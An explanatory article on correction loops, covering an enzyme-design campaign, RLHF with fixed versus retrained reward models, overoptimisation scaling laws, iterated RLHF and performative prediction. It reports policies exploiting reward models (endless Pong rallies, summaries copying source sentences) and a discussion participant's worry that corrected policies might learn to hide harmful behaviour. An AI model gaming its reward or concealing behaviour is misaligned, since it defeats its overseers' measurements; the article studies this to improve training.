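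Qian and colleagues prove that, for several standard optimisers, the model only has to be accurate along the path the search takes, a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere. But the path depends on the model, and old data may not cover it. Their method, UGTL, links measured designs into plausible paths of improvement and trains a generative model on them. It had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five *Design-Bench* tasks. A correction loop can instead take new measurements along the search path.

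### An enzyme in three rounds

In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop in the laboratory. Their starting enzyme made mostly the *trans* form of a product, and they wanted one that made the *cis* form, which has the same atoms in a different spatial arrangement. The team chose five positions in the enzyme to vary. Each can hold any of 20 amino acids, which gives 3.2 million variants.

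Protein engineers usually use directed evolution, in which they change an enzyme slightly, keep the best variant and repeat. That looked unpromising here because no single change to the five positions helped much, and combining the best single changes did not produce a good enzyme either. The effect of each change depended on the others, so a search that made one change at a time could easily get stuck.

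Yang and colleagues therefore began by changing all five positions at random. From 384 samples they obtained 216 distinct usable variants and measured how much of each product form each variant made. They trained five neural networks, each on a random 90 per cent of the data, and used them to choose 90 new variants. After measuring those, they retrained the networks and chose 90 more. They aimed to maximise the *cis* yield minus the *trans* yield.

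| Stage | Variants measured | Total yield of the best | *Cis* to *trans* | *Cis* yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting enzyme | – | about 40% | 1 : 3 | 12% |
| Random variants | 216 | – | – | – |
| First predicted batch | 90 | 93% | 12 : 1 | about 86% |
| Second predicted batch | 90 | 99% | 14 : 1 | 93% |

The 86 per cent follows from the total yield and the ratio. Apart from preliminary tests of single changes, the whole campaign measured 396 of the 3.2 million variants, about 0.01 per cent. It clearly passes the solution test, and it passes the score test because the final yield was measured.

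The campaign had no fixed-model control, but its first predicted batch comes close to one. Networks trained once, on data from random variants, chose those 90 variants. Nearly a third of them beat the best random variant, and the best of them achieved most of the campaign's improvement over the starting enzyme. Retraining the networks and measuring 90 more variants then added about 7 percentage points, which halved the remaining shortfall. That last gain could be due to testing more variants rather than to retraining. Measuring another 90 variants chosen by the original networks would show how much the retraining contributed.

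Yang and colleagues also simulated campaigns on two proteins for which earlier experiments had measured nearly all 160,000 combinations at four positions. Each campaign started with 96 random variants and added four batches of 96, for a total of 480 measurements. These campaigns generally found better variants than random sampling or the average run of directed evolution. They also outperformed a method that trains a predictor once and makes a single round of proposals. In their account of the results, Yang and colleagues do not specify whether both methods had the same number of measurements, so this last comparison may not isolate the benefit of retraining. The helicopter experiments in the previous section are better evidence on this point because they did match the number of samples.

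In the same simulations, the models with the most accurate uncertainty estimates did not necessarily find the best variants. With one way of describing the proteins, the most successful model had the least accurate estimates. This seems at odds with Jones's searches, which stalled when the standard errors were too small. This may be because Yang and colleagues judged the estimates over all combinations, while the search only needs useful estimates for those near the top of the ranking. Errors in the estimates also matter less when choosing 96 variants at a time than when choosing one.

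### Noise, batch size and delay

The yield of the starting enzyme varied between runs, so Yang and colleagues expressed each variant's yield relative to the starting enzyme on the same plate. They measured each predicted variant three times and retested the best one from each batch in separate vials. Repeats matter most when picking the best variant. If 90 variants were equally good and each measurement had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the variant with the highest measurement would appear about 12 points better than it was. Averaging three measurements reduces that to about 7, but the 270 tests required could have covered 270 different variants once each. A network that learns from many related variants averages out some of the noise, so it may be better to test each variant once in an early round and repeat tests only for the top candidates.

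Batch size determines how many choices the laboratory makes before it can correct any of them. If the batch is a family of similar variants that the predictor overrates, 90 measurements may reveal little more than one would. Optimisers tend to produce such batches. *Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) gives an example in which Bayesian optimisation clusters its proposals around one of a function's three equally good maxima.

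Yang and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which draws a random function that is plausible given the predictor and picks the variant that scores highest on it. Different draws have different peaks, so the batch spreads out where the predictor is unsure. In simulations, they also tried a version of expected improvement that chooses the whole batch together, but it was extremely slow and brought no noticeable benefit.

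Laboratories accept large batches because each round takes so long. Yang and colleagues waited about a week for a supplier to deliver the genes for a batch. If they had ordered and tested their 180 predicted variants one at a time, they could have used all the earlier results to choose each one, but waiting for genes alone would have taken about three and a half years. They estimate that directed evolution would have needed around five rounds, because it usually adds one change per round.

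## Reward models trained once and reward models trained throughout

The chemists who improved the enzyme could measure its yield. No instrument measures whether a summary is useful or whether a simulated robot's backflip looks right, so developers of AI systems ask people to judge. Training a policy takes far more judgements than people can supply, so developers fit a reward model to a sample of human judgements and train the policy on the reward model's scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can fit the reward model once, before training the policy, or keep asking people to judge the policy's latest behaviour and refit the reward model throughout training.

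### From comparisons to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people compare two examples of behaviour more consistently than they score one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to collect ratings from 1 to 10. The ratings drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing outputs. Such drift is a serious fault in a correction loop that has to combine old and new measurements.

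The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives two clips of behaviour, A and B, the total scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

*P*(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The formula gives the probability that a person chooses A as 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65), or 73 per cent. Fitting the model means minimising −log *P* for the choices people made. This penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, the fitting procedure reduces the penalty by lowering A's score and raising B's. Since people sometimes click the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance of a random answer, which stops a single mistake from having too much influence.

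The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero, and the score test makes sense only when the predicted and true scores are on a common scale.

During training, the policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ziegler and colleagues' policies produced two million outputs per training run, while people supplied at most 60,000 labels, so the reward model scored more than 30 outputs for every human label.

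### The KL penalty

Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model they started with. KL divergence measures that movement in nats. It is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of log[π(*y*)/ρ(*y*)], where π(*y*) and ρ(*y*) are the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give to an output *y*. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on the penalised reward

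*R*(*y*) = *r*(*y*) − *β* log[π(*y*)/ρ(*y*)],

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises it makes each output's probability proportional to ρ(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

This formula shows why the penalty limits exploitation without correcting any error. Suppose two summaries are equally good and the reference policy is equally likely to write either, but the reward model overrates the first by one point. With *β* = 1, the best policy under the penalty writes the first 2.7 times as often as the second. With *β* = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and with *β* = 0.1 it is about 22,000. A stronger penalty weakens the false preference but never removes it. The penalty would weaken the preference just as much if the first summary really were one point better.

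The penalty helps keep the policy's outputs similar to the reward model's training data. It also keeps the text fluent, whatever the reward. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code once reversed the reward but still kept the policy close to natural language. By the end of training, the policy responded to every prompt with coherent, sexually explicit text, which labellers had been instructed to rate very low.

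### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues corrected their reward model throughout training. Three processes ran at the same time, none waiting for the others to finish:

1. The policy acted in a simulated environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the predicted reward.
2. A program chose pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare.
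3. The reward model was an ensemble of networks, usually three, which continued training on the comparisons received so far.

They collected comparisons quickly at first and then more slowly. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the labelling rate then halved over the first two million time steps. On the Atari video games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels so that it would keep up with the policy. Ross and Bagnell's loop kept all its data, which protects against forgetting what earlier samples showed.

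Each task had a true reward, which the experimenters hid from the policy and used to judge it. They could also replace the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On all eight robot tasks, 700 human labels produced policies nearly as good as those trained directly on the true reward, but the games were harder.

| Game | Result with program-supplied labels, compared with training on the true score |
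|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Large improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | Little success; human labels did better than the true score |

In Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars, which random actions rarely achieve. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and this gave the policy something to learn from.

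Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. For the robot tasks, they used 700 labels supplied by a program and averaged the results over five runs. For the games, they used 5,500 such labels and averaged over three runs. In one version, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model learned nothing about the policy's later behaviour. This version apparently had only 5,000 labels on the games.

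They plotted a learning curve for each task and described the fixed reward model's performance as poor. They describe only one failure in detail, on Pong, a table-tennis game in which a player scores when the opponent misses the ball. In some runs, the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A shortage of labels can't explain this, since 3,300 labels were enough for the corrected reward model on the same game.

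The likely cause is that the early clips showed an untrained player, which constantly misses the ball and hardly ever scores. Comparisons of its play give plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but little that winning one is good. A reward model fitted to them has little basis for rating a winning shot above another safe return. Later clips, from a player that can return the ball, would include some winning shots for people to prefer. The fixed model therefore failed mainly by underrating better play, as Jones's spline underrated a better point nearby.

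Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training. Their experiment is strong evidence that fresh labels help, because the fixed and updated reward models were trained on nearly equal numbers of labels. It is weaker evidence of how often a fixed model fails. In the conference version, they write only that training the reward model in advance "can lead to bizarre behavior". Their fixed model was also unusually weak, because all its data came from the beginning of training. Labels on a competent player's games might have served it much better. The researchers judged policies by their true scores and did not report how far the predicted rewards differed from those scores, so the experiment bears only on the solution test.

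The program normally generated ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and sent people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call disagreement a crude approximation of uncertainty, and would have preferred to choose pairs by estimating how much each answer was likely to improve the reward model. Networks may disagree about a clip because it is odd or confusing, and an answer about such a clip may do little to improve the policy.

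### Optimising harder against a fixed reward model

Overoptimisation means training against a reward model past the point where true quality begins to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them.

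The simplest optimiser they tried was best-of-*n* selection, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one that the reward model rates highest. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward follows

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and its data. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

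The table uses *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 as an illustration and assumes that the reward model's own score equals *d*. In the experiments, that score rose only roughly in proportion to *d*.

| *d* | KL divergence | Responses to choose from | Reward model's score | True reward | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
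| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The true reward peaks at *d* = 2.5 and returns to zero at *d* = 5. A developer looking only at the reward model's score would see steady improvement throughout. Even at the peak, the reward model predicts twice the true reward, so the best available policy fails the score test.

Generating 200 billion responses to one prompt and picking the best is impractical, but reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than sampling can in practice, because each update starts from the previous one. For reinforcement learning, the formula is *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), with different values of *a* and *b*. Gains and losses both appear at a higher KL divergence than with sampling, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024)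 finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

Random noise in the scores would not make the true reward fall. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an output that scores 2 points above average has an expected true quality 1 point above average. The policy then improves by less than the reward model predicts, but it keeps improving. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length long after it stops helping. Labels on the policy's longer answers could correct this error.

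Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but left the true reward about the same. It only made the true reward settle earlier, much as stopping the training would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

More labels helped, even though the reward model stayed fixed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation. Four times as much data brought an improvement that four passes over the same data did not.

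The returns from extra labels diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the true gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. If *K* is not the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the gain by only about 12 per cent. All their comparisons were between responses from the original policy, and their theorem assumes that the pairs are chosen without information about quality. A correction loop differs from this setup by design, because earlier labels shape the policy that writes the next responses.

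Gao and colleagues also calculated how much retraining might raise the true reward. Suppose developers divide the distance *d* into *k* equal stages and fit a new reward model at the start of each. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward from reinforcement learning rises by *b* × *d* × log *k*. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.2 and *d* = 5, four stages would raise it from 3.4 to 4.8. But the calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, which might take a full set of labels at each stage, so the benefit may come partly from more data. The formula also implies that adding stages can raise the reward without limit, which can't be right, so a four-round experiment from 2025 is a better guide.

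### Labels collected before and during training

Ziegler and colleagues had already compared the two approaches using equal numbers of human labels. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each label, a person chose the best of four outputs. For the fixed reward model, all the outputs came from the original language model. For the corrected one, people also judged the current policy's outputs, and the reward model was retrained 19 times during training. Three labellers then compared the resulting policies on each of 1,024 texts per task.

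| Task | Labels for each policy | Preferred the policy with the corrected model | Preferred the policy with the fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful stories | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive stories | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh labels made no clear difference to the stories. The story tasks needed little data, since 5,000 labels worked as well as 20,000, and Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence at 6 or 10 nats. The fixed reward model was probably accurate enough at those divergences.

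Both summarisation policies had 60,000 labels, so the advantage of fresh labels there can't come from having more of them. It may come partly from chance. When Ziegler and colleagues compared two policies trained with fresh labels on the Reddit posts, the one with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time. Doubling the labels is unlikely to have made the policy worse, so two training runs can apparently differ by that much through luck. The advantage of fresh labels was only slightly larger than this difference, though it appeared on both sets of summaries.

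The labellers' preferences were also an imperfect measure of quality. The policy trained with fresh labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. Fresh labels bring a reward model closer to labellers' choices, including any they make for poor reasons.

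Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy all at once also proved difficult. A bug in one part stopped the whole process, and by the time anyone identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

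### Weekly updates

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week. They had first tested fixed reward models by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting one model to each half. They trained a policy on the first model and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model rated the policy more highly than the second did. This test can only reveal errors that the two models do not share, so it may understate the exploitation.

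Bai and colleagues thought the reward models lacked data on very good responses. They had crowdworkers talk to the best policies and choose between replies, added these comparisons to the older ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, they deployed several versions at once. They hardly relied on the KL penalty, which took less than 0.1 points off the reward with *β* at 0.001 and a KL divergence usually below 100 nats.

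Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from this loop to earlier ones trained on the original data. But the loop's policies also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison for helpfulness. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. They trained another on the same number, split about equally among the original dataset, comparisons of responses that an early reward model had scored highest out of several, and comparisons of responses from policies trained in the loop. With all other settings equal, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

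More labels can't explain that result, but it is narrow evidence for correction because both reward models stayed fixed while their policies trained, and the newer labels were for responses from earlier policies. The experiment therefore shows that labels on better responses are more useful than the same number of labels on weaker ones. It doesn't show whether updating a reward model partway through a policy's training helps further, or how much of the gain came from the loop rather than from picking the best of several responses. Still, the third source existed only because earlier rounds had produced better policies.

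Even after the loop, the final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted much higher ratings for the policies than they earned from crowdworkers. To compare the two, Bai and colleagues converted the model's scores and the crowdworkers' choices into Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 174-point lead corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Part of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. Scoring those conversations removed much of the gap, but not all of it. Good responses are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model agreed with people on 74 per cent of comparisons from the original dataset but only 67 per cent of those from the loop.

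Later developers adopted similar loops, often without separating the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more labels. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes reward models and chat models that improved as more preference data arrived, which could be due to either the freshness or the amount of the data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the need for comparisons of the current model's own outputs as one of the two main challenges with preference data. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that repeated collection is widely reported to beat a fixed dataset by a large margin. They could not afford continuous human feedback, so they used a preference model, fitted to existing public datasets, to label their policy's new outputs. Although these labels are fresh, they can't correct the preference model's own errors.

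## Retraining a language model's reward model over several rounds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton only calculated how much refitting a reward model might help. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained one over four rounds and compared several ways of carrying data, reward models and policies from one round to the next. Later reward models agreed better with the true scores and usually led to better policies. However, some overoptimisation remained with every method, and policies that had learned to exploit an early reward model often stayed bad when training continued on a corrected one.

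### Four rounds with a simulated judge

The original policy was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, which Wolf and his co-authors first trained on example answers to instructions. Each round then had four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A judge picks the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model, which starts from the same network in every round, learns from the comparisons.
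4. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy on the reward model's scores for 6,000 steps.

The reward model stayed fixed during those 6,000 steps, so it was corrected only between rounds. Wolf and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the judge and treated its scores as the true ones. The reward models that learned from it had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some versions. Every 300 steps, both the judge and the current reward model scored the policy's responses to 2,000 new instructions. The researchers ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

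The KL penalty was so weak that a policy lost only 0.02 points of reward for moving 200 nats from its reference. Almost nothing therefore stopped the policies from exploiting the reward model.

Three decisions arose in each round.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train the reward model on | Only the newest 1,000; all collected so far; a sample of constant size from all rounds |
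| Which scores to train the policy on | Those of the latest reward model; the average of all reward models' scores; the lowest of their scores; those of one model with averaged parameters |
| Which policy to start from | The original policy; the policy from the last round; a blend |

### How the scores changed

When Wolf and colleagues pooled all the comparisons and restarted from the original policy each time, the gap between the reward model's average score and the judge's narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the judge's score collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence. With each of the three ways of choosing comparisons, the fourth-round policies still had positive scores at that distance. The scores have no natural zero, so the size of the fall matters more than the change of sign.

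The loop therefore improved results on both the score test and the solution test. The gains shrank with each round and levelled off after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth whichever options the researchers chose. The largest improvement also came at an unusually high KL divergence. Bai and colleagues' policies usually stayed below 100 nats, although figures from different models are only roughly comparable.

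More labels cannot explain all of the improvement. In the version that used only the newest comparisons, the reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons in both the first and fourth rounds, and the policy restarted from the same place. The fourth round still went much better, and the main difference was which policy had written the responses. This is good evidence that comparisons of a trained policy's responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original policy's responses. However, this version had four seeds while the others had eight, and the loop needed 3,000 earlier comparisons to produce the policy that wrote the fourth round's responses.

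Average scores can agree while a reward model is still wrong about the responses it rates highest. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full score distributions, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. The distributions converged early in training, then diverged as the policy moved further from its starting point. This happened in every round, but fastest in the first.

This comparison of distributions can miss serious errors because it ignores which response received which score. If the reward model scores three responses −1, 0 and 1, and the judge scores them 1, 0 and −1, the distributions are identical but the rankings are opposite.

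The judge and the models limit how far the results apply to practice. The same judge labelled the comparisons and scored the policies, so the experiment measured how well the reward models learned that judge's preferences, including any bad ones. The judge also gives the same answer every time, unlike human labellers. The models were very small by current standards. Wolf and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve, but that finding came from a single round.

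### Pooling old data

Pooling all past comparisons led to the best policies, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and its advantage was already visible in the second round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, since by the fourth round the pooled reward model had learned from 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The constant-sized sample supports this explanation, because it mixed old and new comparisons without increasing the total and did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

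They do not describe a version that fits a reward model once to 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses. So it is unclear how much of the pooled version's improvement since the first round came from the loop and how much from having four times as many labels.

Old comparisons may also contain information that new ones lack, because both responses in a pair come from the same policy. If the latest policy pads every answer with needless text, comparing two of its answers shows which is better, but not that padding is bad. Earlier comparisons may include pairs in which only one answer was padded and the judge preferred the other, and training the reward model only on the newest data leaves those pairs out.

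Pooling adds computing time but no labelling. If each reward model makes one pass over its data, the pooled models process 10,000 comparisons over four rounds (1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000), while models trained only on the newest data process 4,000. If people supply the labels, the extra computing will probably be a small part of the total cost.

Keeping the old reward models instead of the old data worked less well. With the small reward models, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their parameters did much better than using the latest one alone, possibly because combining the models preserves early errors. Suppose a padded answer worth 1 point gets scores of 6, 2, 1 and 1 from the four reward models, and a better answer worth 2 points gets 0, 1, 2 and 2. The latest reward model ranks the answers correctly, but the padded answer has the higher average score (2.5 against 1.25) and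 the higher minimum score (1 against 0). With the larger reward models, which presumably made fewer such errors, using the average or minimum score was almost as good by the fourth round as pooling the data.

### Why a better reward model does not repair the policy

Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A version that sampled comparisons in the same way but restarted the policy improved in every round. The continued policies had also trained for 24,000 steps by the end, compared with 6,000 for a restarted policy, so they had more opportunity to overoptimise.

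The blend was a compromise between these two. If *η* is a number between 0 and 1, the parameters of the next starting policy are

next start = (1 − *η*) × last start + *η* × last trained policy.

An *η* of 1 continues from the trained policy, and an *η* of 0 discards the last round's training. The blended policies improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward models, but they did not catch up with the restarted ones. Runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

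Refitting the reward model changes the scores for future responses, but not the policy's parameters. Further training has to reverse the earlier changes using only responses that the policy still produces. Suppose exploitation has reduced the probability of a good kind of answer to 1 in 10,000. A batch of 256 responses, the number Wolf and colleagues list in their settings, then has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of containing such an answer. In most batches the corrected reward model scores only bad answers, so training moves the policy towards the least bad of them, or favours none if they all get the same score.

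In principle, perfect optimisation under a KL penalty to a fixed reference leads to the same policy from any starting point, but a short run that hardly ever samples a good answer may end far from that policy. Wolf and colleagues similarly argue that the continued policies failed to recover because their responses had lost variety.

Restarting also has a drawback, because it discards what the policy learned correctly along with what it learned from the reward model's errors. Each new policy has only one round of training to regain earlier improvements. Wolf and colleagues suggest that blended policies might do as well or better after more rounds.

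A participant in an online discussion of reward models proposed a less drastic reset. Developers would save a checkpoint of the policy, train the policy on the current reward model, and collect human feedback on the result. They would then refit the reward model to that feedback, return the policy to the checkpoint and train it again. Once people approved of the result, it would become the next checkpoint. A policy that exploited the reward model would help to reveal its errors and then be discarded, while developers would keep the progress that people had approved.

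Another participant thought that exploiting a reward model mainly wastes labels. In their view, each batch of feedback allows a little more optimisation, and the reward model never has to be reliable everywhere, because developers end up using only the policy. The proposer worried that once training has rewarded harmful behaviour, later corrections might teach the policy to hide it rather than stop it. The continued policies provide no evidence about hidden behaviour, but they suggest that exploitation can do more than waste labels, since fresh labels and new reward models did not fix them.

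If each of four stages takes three attempts, rolling back requires twelve training runs and twelve batches of feedback instead of four of each. The proposer expected the procedure to need far more feedback than ordinary training and suggested using the extra amount to measure how unreliable reward models are. Wolf and his co-authors used a similar procedure, but they always restarted from the original policy and never waited for approval.

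### When repeated refitting settles

A new reward model changes the policy, and the new policy writes different responses for the next reward model to learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general case, in which predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict. In one of its examples, a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it predicts may default, and the higher interest makes default more likely.

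Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters. Using the model produces data that depend on *θ*, and fitting the model to those data gives new parameters. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if refitting it to the data it produces leaves it unchanged. They prove that repeated refitting approaches a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

If the model's parameters change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most the sensitivity *ε* times that distance. Refitting minimises a penalty for wrong predictions. The constant *γ* is the least curvature of that penalty, so a large *γ* means the data determine the best parameters firmly. The constant *β* limits how fast the penalty's slope can change when the data or the parameters change. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that factor is 0.5, four refits reduce the distance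 to a sixteenth or less.

The simplest case is a model that predicts the same number, *θ*, every time, with squared error as its loss. The best fit is the average outcome, *γ* equals *β*, and repeated refitting converges if *ε* is below 1. The table shows refitting from *θ* = 0 for two ways in which the outcome might depend on the prediction.

| Refits | Outcome 1 + 0.5*θ*, newest data only | Outcome 1 − 1.5*θ*, newest data only | Outcome 1 − 1.5*θ*, all data pooled |
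|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1.875 | −1.625 | 0.391 |
| Stable value | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the first outcome rule, *ε* is 0.5 and each refit halves the distance to 2. With the second rule, *ε* is 1.5. A prediction that is too high lowers the outcome so much that the next prediction is too low, and each error is 1.5 times as large as the last. Something similar could happen with a reward model that overrates long answers. The policy would start to write very long ones, and a reward model trained on the new labels might then overrate short ones.

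Pooling the data stops these swings, because old outcomes limit how far each refit can move the prediction. This may be another reason pooling helped in the four-round experiment. But Perdomo and colleagues show that if the outcome is 1 + *εθ* with *ε* above 1, refitting to the newest data pushes the prediction ever further from the stable value. With *ε* = 1.5, pooling slows this growth but does not stop it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) derives a weaker condition for refitting to settle when the data respond only partly to the model. It replaces *ε* with (1 − *α*)*ε*, where *α* is zero when the data respond fully. With *α* at 0.5, refitting can therefore settle for values of *ε* up to twice as large.

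Language models generally do not meet the condition. Wolf and colleagues treat the reward model as the fitted model and the policy's responses as its data, and they note that a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the best policy. They used a KL penalty strength of 0.0001. At that strength, if the reward model scores one of two otherwise equally likely answers 0.001 points higher, the best policy writes it about 22,000 times as often as the other. If a refit reverses that difference, the proportions reverse too. A stronger penalty makes the data less sensitive to the reward model, and at a strength of 1 the same refit hardly changes the policy.

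*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that refitting is not guaranteed to settle if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. It may still settle in practice. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit applicants who changed details such as their number of open credit lines to appear less risky. A version of refitting that adjusted the model one small step at a time settled when the applicants responded weakly but not when they responded strongly. None of the sensitivities tested, including the weak ones, met the condition that guarantees settling for this version.

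Retraining can also settle on a model that does not have the lowest error. Suppose a model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + *θ*, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2*θ*. Retraining settles at *θ* = 0.25, where the model predicts 75 per cent and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. At *θ* = 1/3, the model predicts 83 per cent and the coin lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. The average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the higher *θ* makes the outcome easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the stable model is close to the one with the lowest error when *ε*, the sensitivity of the data to the model, is small.

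Both ideas concern prediction errors, so the theorem is about the score test, not the solution test. A stable reward model can rate its policy's answers accurately and still underrate better answers that the policy never produces, much as Jones's spline underrated a better point nearby.

The basic theorem also assumes that each refit uses the exact distribution of the data. Perdomo and colleagues extend it to finite samples, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. If *ε* times the permitted distance from the stable model is 0.1, going from two dimensions to ten multiplies the main term in that number by 100 million. Such a guarantee has little practical use for text.

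### Updating the evaluator during training

Three experiments from 2025 updated the evaluator while the policy was training, instead of at the end of a round. Only one based the updates on checks against known answers.

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models to solve mathematics problems. Their reward model had 1.5 billion parameters and compared each solution with a reference answer. At every step, the policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training favoured those with above-average scores. The reward model then learned from pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect.

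A program called Math-Verify picked the correct solutions by comparing the policy's final answers with the reference answers. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, but so were 204 of the 738 it rejected. Hong and colleagues created the incorrect examples instead of taking them from the rejected solutions. They had a language model turn each correct solution into an incorrect one and used Math-Verify to confirm that the new answer was wrong.

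The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on five benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

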